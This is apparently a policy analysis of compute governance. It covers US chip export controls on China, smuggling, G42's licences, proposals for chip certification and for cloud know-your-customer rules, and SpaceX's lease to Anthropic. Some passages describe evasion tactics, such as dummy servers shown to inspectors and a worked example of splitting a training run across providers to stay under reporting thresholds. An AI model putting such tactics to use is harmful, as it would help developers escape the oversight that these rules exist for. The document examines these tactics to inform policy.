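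Estimates of what the November 2026 rules would cost Nvidia also differed. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expected them to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because the company had a backlog of orders from elsewhere. She had an incentive to reassure investors, but the earlier figures support her forecast. When demand for chips exceeds supply, a government can order a supplier to refuse some customers at little cost to the supplier. The same order would cost the supplier much more in a slump, and Nvidia would presumably fight it harder.

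### The price of an H200 licence

President Donald Trump announced in December 2025, after meeting China's leader Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an older chip but still capable of training modern AI models. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that the Commerce Department attached a month later:

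- The exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to customers in the United States.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips' performance and security.
- The chips paid a 25% tariff when they entered the United States on the way to China.

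The government had the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States so that it could tax them as imports, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. If the tariff applied to all of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October 2026, it raised around $600 million.

None of these conditions required a Chinese developer to test its models for dangerous abilities or to tell anyone what it was training. The first two protected American customers, including the frontier developers that any domestic safety policy would have to restrain.

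The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records in November 2026. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and equivalent AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868 of them, or 26%. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports the approvals for four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, which together make up 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, doubted that the department had done a serious national security review.

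A company and its subsidiary could also be approved for more chips together than the limit for one customer. Khaleej Times reported a maximum of 75,000 chips for each approved buyer, but Nvidia had approval to send 75,000 to Tencent, and AMD a similar number to a Tencent subsidiary, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The records marked these orders "not shipped".

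### Beijing turns the chips away

In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the American and Chinese governments had both cleared the H200 chip and that production for China was restarting. Two months later, about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy the chip, but none had received any. One of Khaleej Times' sources said the companies had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. In July, Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few.

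Sales then picked up, but most of the chips seem to have stayed in Hong Kong. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in November, after the Chinese government withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each. On 17 November, Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but she didn't give a reason.

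The Chinese government had at least two motives. It wanted its technology companies to buy Chinese processors, and had earlier considered letting them import H200s only if they also bought domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. It was also reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the H200s. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* connects that worry to the routing of the chips through US territory. If so, the routing that let the US government inspect the chips and collect its money also gave the Chinese government a reason to distrust them.

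Chinese companies clearly wanted Nvidia's hardware, but their government overruled them. It was able to do so partly because the companies had other ways of getting the same chips. Official chip sales provide weak leverage when the seller's government allows them and the buyer's government would rather block them.

The episode also tests Huang's main argument for selling to China. He had argued for months that keeping American chipmakers out would help their Chinese competitors, and ASML's finance chief makes a similar argument about lithography. Some US officials came to agree with Huang, and hoped that controlled sales of the H200 would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. The Chinese government pursued self-sufficiency anyway, even with hundreds of thousands of American chips waiting across the border. Huang could reply that Beijing had learned from three years of controls not to rely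 on American supply, and that an offer in 2022 would have gone better. That may be true, but it gives no reason to expect much from another offer now.

### How much gets through without a licence

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that smuggled chips supplied about 22% of China's AI computing power that year, and that chips Chinese companies rented in other countries supplied another 24%. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports both estimates without a method or a margin of error. The smuggling estimate should have a wide margin because smugglers hide their sales. Rented chips are easier to estimate, since a data centre with a large Chinese tenant is fairly hard to hide.

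In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China. That is slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October, although the $2.5 billion covers whole servers and the courts have not yet tested the allegation. Indictments cover only the diversions that prosecutors have traced, so adding up the amounts would give a minimum, provided that the charges hold, whereas the think tank's percentage is an attempt to estimate the total.

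Smugglers usually send servers through third countries and intermediary companies. An indictment described by Mint shows how they can defeat an inspection. In December 2025, an American export-control officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check that a company still had its Nvidia servers. The company allegedly showed the officer dummy servers labeled with stickers peeled from the real ones. The visit helped prosecutors build their case, but according to the indictment, the company had already bought at least $510 million worth of servers and sent them to China.

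Until recently, the US government did little checking. It had eight such officers worldwide in 2025, including one for Southeast Asia, based in Singapore. After Congress provided more money, the number was due to reach 20 by the end of 2026, and it could reach 65 a year later if Congress approves the president's budget request.

The November 2026 rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. The department may take further measures against countries that tolerate evasion, such as import restrictions or a lower export-control status, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). But people in the industry told Mint that, because of the rule, smaller data-centre companies with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to smuggle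 their chips into China than to look for new tenants.

### A supplier that did not want to refuse

Nvidia has complied with export controls while lobbying to loosen them. Huang campaigned for the H200 licences and joined Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026. Nvidia also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never gave permission, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

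For years Huang said there was no evidence of smuggling to China. As late as November 2025, he said in an interview that Nvidia had found "no diversion". Under oath in the Senate on 3 December 2026, he said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

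The hearing dealt mostly with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities have investigated for more than two years over possible diversion.

Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025. The US government blacklisted the company about 17 months later, in November 2026. A supplier can evidently act on a suspicion much faster than a government. It can also keep that suspicion private. Five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still telling the public that Nvidia had found no diversion.

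Nvidia could do more to check where its chips are. By December 2025 it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in, and it offered this to customers as an option. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one way to check a chip's location. A nearby server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. The chip cannot appear closer than it is, because signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If somebody had moved a chip from Singapore to Beijing, its reply would reach a server in Singapore at least 40 milliseconds later.

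Nvidia has nonetheless opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory and require companies to report diversion. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that since the scandal, Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and is promoting a tool called Fleet Intelligence to detect diverted chips. These changes are welcome, but a customer who intends to smuggle chips will not switch on an optional check.

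### Conditions for G42

In October 2023, the United States extended its chip export controls to the Middle East, and the UAE then needed American permission to buy advanced chips. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the country's main AI company. US officials worried about G42's links to China.

In 2024, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42. As part of the deal, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and gave assurances about the security of the American technology it would receive. G42 thus changed its conduct in exchange for access. Part of that change was easy to verify, because an inspector can see whether a rack contains Huawei hardware. Detecting whether someone abroad is using the machines under a false name is much harder.

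G42 is building a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which will include Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. As of October 2026, the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the campus, were due to start operating that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that the company's licences came with security conditions and that it already had safeguards against diversion and unauthorised remote access, according to Il Denaro's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*.

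The US government then removed most of the licensing. A rule of 10 July 2026 let G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies operating in the UAE obtain AI chips without individual licences. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, lists the reasons the Commerce Department gave: the UAE's help against Iran, including in the war that began that February, its trade with the United States, and its investments there, worth over $1 trillion. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* adds that the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran. None of these reasons concerns how G42 runs its data centres.

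Under the one remaining condition, the special status of G42 and Core42 ends in April 2027 unless they become American companies or the Commerce Department renews it. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a requirement and did not know whether incorporating in a US state would be enough or whether G42 would have to sell a majority stake. Emirati officials have indicated that they plan a company mostly owned by American investors.

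The expiry date gives the US government a regular chance to reconsider, which matters because a buyer that already has its chips has less reason to keep its promises. American ownership would go further by bringing G42 directly under US law. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics still fear G42 could rent its capacity to Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule preserved the approved companies' access and kept a licence requirement for other buyers in the UAE, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

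### Emirati money in American AI

The UAE has leverage of its own. G42 co-founded MGX, the fund that backs OpenAI's Stargate venture, and the country has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Microsoft and OpenAI have planned data centres in the UAE, so the rule that freed G42 from licensing also removed limits on those data centres. An American developer that wants Emirati capital and electricity has good reason to support chip exports to the UAE, whatever the security risks.

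Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Democrats call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. There is no public proof that the investment influenced the chip decisions. Still, a government cannot be relied on to use its control over chip sales to enforce safety conditions if buyers can pay for leniency in some other way.

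### Refusal and conditional sale compared

Refusing to sell chips limited what Chinese developers could buy, though less than intended. If the Institute for Progress is right, smuggled and rented chips together supplied 46% of China's AI computing power in 2026. Researchers in both countries put American models about six months ahead of Chinese ones, but nobody knows how much of that gap the controls caused. As with ASML's machines, there was no safety condition that a Chinese developer could meet to regain access.

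Attaching conditions to chip sales changed G42's conduct, but the same approach failed in China with the H200. The UAE had no chip industry to protect and wanted enough chips to fill one of the world's largest data centres, whereas China had its own chipmakers and a government determined to support them. G42 also got access to the newest chips, while the H200 was two generations behind them by late 2026. The Emirati deal is therefore weak evidence that China, or any other country with an alternative, would accept conditions.

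Compliance is also easier to check in Abu Dhabi. A few owners with a lot to lose are installing their chips on one very large campus, and G42 will need new chips every year or two. By contrast, the company whose warehouse held dummy servers had apparently already sent the real ones to China.

### Chips in return for a certified safety regime

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has proposed making countries' access to advanced chips depend on how they regulate AI safety. His model is nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts what each country may have. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for developing frontier models and certify countries whose regulation met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. A country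 that failed could reform its regulation and apply again.

He would build this up from the existing export controls in four steps:

1. The US and its allies give each advanced chip a unique identity and record every transfer. Belfield thinks that reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder of a missing chip is responsible for it. Auditors make random checks.
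3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips, such as location verification, or a component that slows the chip down unless it keeps receiving a signed approval.
4. The members withhold advanced chips from countries that stay outside the agency.

The agreement would need only a few members at first, because the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the important parts of the supply chain. Belfield also argues that countries cannot escape the agreement by stockpiling chips, since they go out of date within a few years.

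He acknowledges that the scheme would encourage smuggling, that other countries might resent being divided into those allowed advanced chips and those denied them, and that China might see it as hostile. He names the UAE as a buyer that could object. On smuggling, he replies that existing controls already create the incentive and that most assessments found little diversion. That was a fair summary in 2024, but it is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 22%. The registry in his first step would help, but it would have to work before anyone could rely on the fourth step.

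On China, he replies that a path to legal imports is better than a flat ban. China's rejection of the H200 is evidence against this, although the comparison is imperfect. The H200 was an old chip that came with a tariff and had to pass through American territory, and China might accept the newest chips with an international inspector. But it would also have to open its AI developers to that inspector, a much bigger concession than paying a tariff.

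The Emirati case suggests another difficulty with the agreement, which works only if chip-producing countries refuse lucrative sales to allies with poor safety regimes. In July 2026, the US government relaxed its controls for the UAE partly because the UAE had joined a war. Belfield's agency could certify or fail a country, but chip-producing governments, which often put other goals first, would still decide whether to act on the result.

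### Does any of this apply at home?

Belfield would use the same incentive inside countries, which would cover companies that export controls do not, such as a developer in San Francisco. A government could let a developer accumulate a very large cluster only if the developer accepted oversight, which might include notice of big training runs, risk assessments and independent tests.

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, thinks controls on compute are the wrong tool for regulating AI domestically. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he accepts that export controls have worked reasonably well against China, though he expects them to fail once China has its own chip industry. But export controls are meant to limit or deny a capability to an adversary, and he considers it senseless to deny compute to one's own economy. He argues that a government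 requirement for chips to inspect the computations they run would create a security hole in all of them, and perhaps a means of surveillance. It would also give users a reason to move to unmonitored hardware, where they can already run sophisticated models.

Ball also warns that controls tend to grow, and the US record fits his account fairly well. US officials began in 2022 with a narrow range of products for China, and within about two years they were proposing to regulate large clusters around the world. The Trump administration dropped that rule, then brought back licensing for five countries in November 2026 because chips were still leaking.

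Ball's argument is strong against chips that monitor their users but weaker against Belfield's domestic proposal, which would apply to a handful of companies with enormous clusters and need not deny compute to anyone who accepts oversight. A government can license large data centres without requiring back doors in their chips. Ball himself supports one bargain of this type, in which the government speeds up permits for large computing clusters and their owners meet strict cybersecurity standards. He doubts that it could extend to the rest of frontier AI safety, such as research on keeping models under control or monitoring for misuse, because those tasks depend on what a developer does with its models and not on how many chips it has.

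The politics currently favor Ball's position. When US officials wrote the conditions for H200 sales, they required Nvidia to put American customers first but required nothing of those customers in return.

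## A rule that cloud providers identify and report their customers

Controls on chip exports do little about customers who rent the chips. In 2023 a Chinese company could use Nvidia processors in an American data centre over the internet, and the cloud provider did not have to find out who it was. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a large AI model. Researchers who favoured the idea also wanted providers to check American developers and cut off those that broke safety rules.

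### Two orders and a draft rule

The proposal drew on two presidential orders. Donald Trump's order of January 2021, aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers, told the Commerce Secretary to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement that providers report foreign customers' training runs. Both requirements relied on a law that lets a president control dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency, so neither covered an American company renting from an American cloud provider. Biden used a different law, the Defense Production Act, to make American developers report their own large training runs.

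The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) contains the draft rule. (The bureau is the Commerce Department's export-control office. It shares the abbreviation BIS with the Bank for International Settlements.) Its main duties, according to Fist, in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, were these:

- Providers would verify foreign customers' identities and keep records of them.
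- Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would do the same. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* adds that a provider would have 30 days to drop a reseller that it knew, or should have known, had left problems unfixed.
- Providers would report within 15 days when they knew that a foreign customer's purchase could result in a large model with dangerous capabilities. The report would cover the customer, the compute, the expected dates and the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

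The draft rule left out the threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order. It described the models only as having "at least tens of billions of parameters" and abilities that could help with cyberattacks. The threshold was the number providers most needed, because they can count operations while a model is training but can't check its abilities before it exists.

The draft also gave the government some power to make providers refuse service. The department could order them to restrict a foreign customer with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or all customers in a country where such activity was common. Providers would have 180 days to comply, twice as long as a large training run may take. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that nothing allowed the government to stop a foreign customer from training a model merely because somebody might misuse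 it later.

The Department of Commerce (2024) accepted comments until 29 April 2024. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, supported the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but called the proposed measures ineffective. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, draws on earlier comments by ITIF and a trade group to describe how customers could get around an identity check by using stolen documents, shell companies, or an account bought after it has passed. A presidential advisory committee had warned in 2023 that checking every foreign customer would raise privacy problems and make American clouds less competitive. Microsoft, however, had itself called for identity checks on customers of advanced AI computing.

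Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks, which rested on Trump's own 2021 order. In autumn 2025, Lu still described the rule as a draft. The November 2026 export rule also deals with computing rented to Chinese companies, but it works through the supply of chips, whereas the 2024 draft would have relied on what providers know about their customers.

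### Borrowing from the banks

The fullest case for identity checks came before the draft rule, in Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They argue that a seller cannot take back an exported chip, but a cloud provider always knows how much a customer is using and can cut them off at any time. They therefore opposed a July 2023 bill that would have banned helping customers in China and Macau use controlled chips remotely. They expected that under a ban American cloud providers would lose business and China would be pushed to develop its own capacity.

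Egan and Heim model their proposal on banking rules. American banks must verify who their customers are, find out who ultimately owns a company, look harder at risky customers and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim would require cloud providers to run similar checks on any customer whose compute exceeds a threshold, initially set at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The provider would collect the company's registration, the names of its directors and owners, and a general statement of what the compute is for. It would then check the names against government lists and report high-risk customers.

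A customer's total compute use grows as it uses the chips, so the provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either about as much compute as a frontier developer or far less.

Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. American regulators did not enforce their first reporting law for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty for the Bank of Boston led more banks to comply, but customers became better at evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring. Compliance is also expensive, costing US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. A cloud scheme should cost far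 less, since only a few providers and customers operate at the scale of frontier AI.

Heim and colleagues put identity checks into a larger scheme with four roles for cloud providers:

1. Securing: the provider protects its buildings, hardware and networks so that nobody steals a customer's model. Current measures probably stop opportunistic thieves but not hackers backed by a state.
2. Record keeping: the provider stores data on who used how much compute, which investigators can consult after an accident.
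3. Verifying: the provider checks that a customer is who it claims to be and that its use of the chips fits what it has declared.
4. Enforcing: the provider slows, pauses or refuses service, for instance until a developer proves that it has told the government about a large run.

Enforcement would turn this rule into leverage over American developers, but it has the least support in US law. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies but gives it no regular way to verify the answers. Heim and colleagues think that providers could halt training runs on the government's behalf only under new legislation, and that developers should be able to appeal.

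### What the provider can see

A cloud provider already collects much of what the scheme needs, mainly to send bills and keep its machines running. Heim and colleagues go through the types of data and how easily a customer could falsify them:

| Type of data | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment details, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
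| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Almost impossible |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Content | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | It is already hidden |

Providers can rule out most customers from billing data alone, because very few rent tens of thousands of linked chips. Network data help show what those chips are doing. As of 2024, chips in the first and longest stage of training would run at a fairly constant rate, exchange data among themselves in regular patterns and, unlike chips that serve the public, have little contact with the internet.

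Researchers trained software to recognise such patterns using data from more than 3,000 jobs, and it told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would do as well in a commercial cloud, because the test data came from a narrow range of hardware and software. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error results in a false report to a regulator. The patterns also change with training methods. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, so part of the training looks like ordinary use.

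None of these measurements shows whether a developer trained its model on virus genomes or whether the model passed a safety test. A provider could enforce a rule that developers notify the government before a large training run, but to enforce a rule about what a model can do, it would need a certificate from someone who has examined the model.

Confidential computing might eventually supply part of that evidence. Some processors can run code in a sealed area that even the cloud provider cannot inspect, and can certify which code ran there. A customer could then prove that it had run a particular safety test without revealing the model. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose in commercial use.

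### One training run, counted and split

To estimate the size of a training run, a provider multiplies four numbers:

total operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose a customer rents 60,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days and achieves 34% utilisation. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds. The total is

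60,000 × 10^15 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

This is about 60% above the threshold in Biden's order and 16 times the European Union's 10^25.

Heim and colleagues use the same chips, days and utilisation but arrive at 10^26, which implies a peak speed of only about 6.3 × 10^14. With 50,000 chips, the run would exceed the threshold only at the higher speed, so a rule has to specify which speed providers should use. The provider also can't assume that all the chips worked on one model. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as its final training run, so a customer's total is only an upper limit for any single run.

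Now suppose the customer uses one provider for 45 days, saves the half-trained model, and finishes training it with a second provider. Each provider counts 0.79 × 10^26 operations, which is below the threshold. The first provider's meter would pass Egan and Heim's 50% warning after 28 days, but the customer would leave a few hours before the 80% warning. Running the two halves one after the other is much easier than running them at once, which requires very fast connections between the two companies' data centres.

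Heim and colleagues would identify the customer by measuring the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer using 60,000 chips at this rate would reach 10^26 operations in 57 days, so the provider could ask questions in the first week. But the rate also needs a threshold, and Biden's order set one for large clusters at 10^20 operations a second. This cluster's peak is 6 × 10^19, so on these figures it could train a model that must be reported in two months while staying below the cluster threshold.

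Providers could also compare customer lists. Competition law may restrict this, although US authorities have said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause problems. They could use a cryptographic method that reveals only the customers they have in common. Congress could also make it a crime to split purchases to avoid reporting, as it did with bank transactions.

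Heim and colleagues also argue that splitting a run across providers becomes impractical when the threshold is just above the compute used for the largest existing models. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much compute, so a developer would need more than ten providers to stay under the threshold with each, which is probably too many to manage in secret. But Anthropic openly buys from at least six providers, so using several clouds is no longer suspicious in itself, and a run only two or three times the threshold would be fairly easy to hide among them.

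### Foreign clouds and cheaper training

A customer can also avoid American providers. The draft covered their foreign resellers but not, for example, a Malaysian company that bought Nvidia chips and rented them out itself. The Institute for Progress's estimate of how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad suggests that this gap is large. Fist thinks it may sometimes be better to keep a foreign customer on an American cloud, where the government can still learn something about the customer, than to drive it elsewhere.

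Egan and Heim would start with allies and build an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. Countries that refused to join could lose access to advanced chips, an idea similar to Belfield's. Even friendly governments might object to American companies reporting on their citizens and firms. Europe's highest court has twice struck down data-sharing arrangements with the United States over privacy. Heim and colleagues suggest that, for customers in allied countries, providers could instead report to the customer's own government, which would then share some of the information.

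Falling compute needs are a harder problem. If better algorithms halve the compute required for a given ability every year (an illustrative rate), the run in the example would need only 2 × 10^25 operations three years later, far below the American threshold. A developer could do it with 7,500 of the same chips.

Egan and Heim would review the threshold regularly, and might also raise it if society became better at coping with such models. But lowering it to keep covering one dangerous ability would subject more and more customers to the rule, many of them harmless. How serious this is depends on the purpose of the threshold. If the government wants early warning of new abilities, a high threshold can work for years, because those abilities will probably appear first in the largest runs. If it wants to keep an existing ability from spreading, the threshold will fail fairly soon.

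Some customers may not need a large training run. In a postscript to Fist's article, Jordan Schneider asks why a Chinese company would train a model from scratch when it can download a good Western one. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some smaller models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and leave those to other safeguards.

### How far the Constitution lets a provider look

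American law distinguishes between a provider's own records and its customers' data, and Lu applies that distinction to AI training. The Fourth Amendment protects against unreasonable government searches, but the Supreme Court held in 1979 that it does not protect the list of numbers a person dials, because the telephone company records them for its own business. Chip hours and payment details are similar, so Lu expects courts to allow the government to collect them.

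She thinks customers have a much better claim to privacy in encrypted code and training data. In 2018, the US Supreme Court protected records of a mobile phone's location even though the phone company held them. No court has decided the question for AI training in the cloud, and foreign companies may have a weaker claim than American ones.

The amendment also applies to a private company that searches on the government's behalf. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that Google was not doing so when it found child abuse images, because the law required it to report images it knew about but not to look for them. Lu thinks the draft cloud rule would be similarly safe, since it covered only training runs that a provider knew about. But this limit also weakens the rule, because a provider that never looks for such runs will have little to report.

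The First Amendment limits what the government can force companies to say. Courts usually accept requirements to disclose plain facts, which would include the size and date of a training run. Lu expects them to examine a duty to report whether a model could help a hacker more strictly, because that is a matter of judgement. She also argues that an order to write software that breaks customers' encryption would be compelled speech. Apple made that argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI found another way to unlock it, so the court never settled the question. Some scholars reply that code isn't speech if it only performs a function.

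These objections would defeat a scheme in which cloud providers read their customers' code, but neither Egan and Heim nor Heim and colleagues propose that. They matter less for a threshold based on the number of operations. The draft rule was more vulnerable to them because its test depended on a model's abilities, and replacing that test with a numerical threshold would have made the rule easier to defend and follow. The drawback, as Lu recognises, is that regulators may learn little about the danger from the data that raise the fewest privacy concerns.

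### Checking yourself, your investment or your rival

The rule assumes that the provider and the developer are separate companies with different interests. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so no outside provider can report it or refuse it service. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's use of its own data centres, and suggest inspections and protection for whistleblowers. They also propose a registry of chip sales, so that the government could compare the chips a company bought with the clusters it declared.

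A provider that owns part of its customer has a weaker form of the same conflict. Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, so it could lose far more than rental fees if its report stopped one of Anthropic's training runs. Heim and colleagues call for extra outside scrutiny of such partnerships and raise the possibility of using competition law to limit them.

Other providers, such as SpaceX, compete with their customers and might be too eager to monitor them. The 2024 draft would have required providers to report information on a foreign customer's training practices, and Fist doubted that a French AI laboratory would want an American competitor to collect that information. Confidential computing could let the laboratory prove the necessary facts directly to the government, though the provider would still know how many chips the laboratory was using and when.

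## Withdrawing cloud service: SpaceX and Anthropic, Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

A cloud provider can also cut off a customer without a government telling it to. In May 2026 Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX could take back the computing capacity it rents to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. SpaceX has since rented Anthropic much more capacity. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit that, according to press reports, had used them to store Palestinians' phone calls, but the Israeli army had other clouds it could use.

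### The Colossus lease

In February 2026, SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, including Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built to train its AI, Grok. On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1's capacity, which is more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* recounts that Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" three months earlier.

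Both companies had practical reasons to make a deal. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. It was short of chips and was limiting its customers' use. xAI had moved its training to the larger Colossus 2 and, by one account, was using only 11% of its chips' potential. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and a large tenant would look better to investors than idle hardware.

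*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), quotes posts in which Musk also gave a moral reason. He wrote that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic to learn how they made Claude good for humanity, and that they had impressed him. SpaceX, he said, would provide compute to AI companies that took the right steps, but reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Suppliers rarely place public safety conditions on a frontier developer's compute, so it matters whether this one has any force.

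### Does the contract contain the condition?

Four public sources describe the arrangement, and only Musk's posts mention harm.

| Source | What it says about the lease | Condition about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's posts, May 2026 | SpaceX may take the capacity back | Yes, undefined |
| Press release, 6 May 2026 | Anthropic gets all of Colossus 1 | None |
| SpaceX's prospectus, 20 May 2026 | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029; either side may leave on 90 days' notice | None in the passage on the contract |
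| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026, amended in November | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029; 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 | None in the reported terms |

*Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) and *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'* (Hajdari) both noted in May that nobody had confirmed the condition was in the contract. Filings since then have not settled the question, because a prospectus only summarises a contract. The full text could still contain a clause about harm, or a more ordinary list of forbidden uses that Musk was paraphrasing.

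More probably, Musk was describing the 90-day exit in grander language. A week after SpaceX published its prospectus, he explained the exit without mentioning harm to humanity. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he said that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight". SpaceX also gave Google a similar exit, so it can hardly have devised these terms to control Anthropic's models. Google's contract, quoted in robonomics's *SpaceX*, costs $920 million a month and lets either side leave on 90 days' notice after December 2026.

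No one has said who would judge the harm, either. Hajdari found no stated threshold, and Willison presumed that Musk would decide for himself. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI and cites recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what autonomous systems can do unintentionally. Anthropic cannot tell from Musk's post whether such an incident would entitle SpaceX to take back its chips, so it cannot tell what to do, or stop doing, to keep them. A condition this vague may make a developer nervous, but it gives little guidance.

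### What 90 days' notice allows

The exit clause lets SpaceX end the lease after the initial periods without giving a reason. SpaceX could do so because it feared Claude, wanted the chips for Grok, or had a higher offer from another customer. It would not have to prove harm, and Anthropic would have no finding to contest. In that respect, the clause is stronger than the condition in Musk's post.

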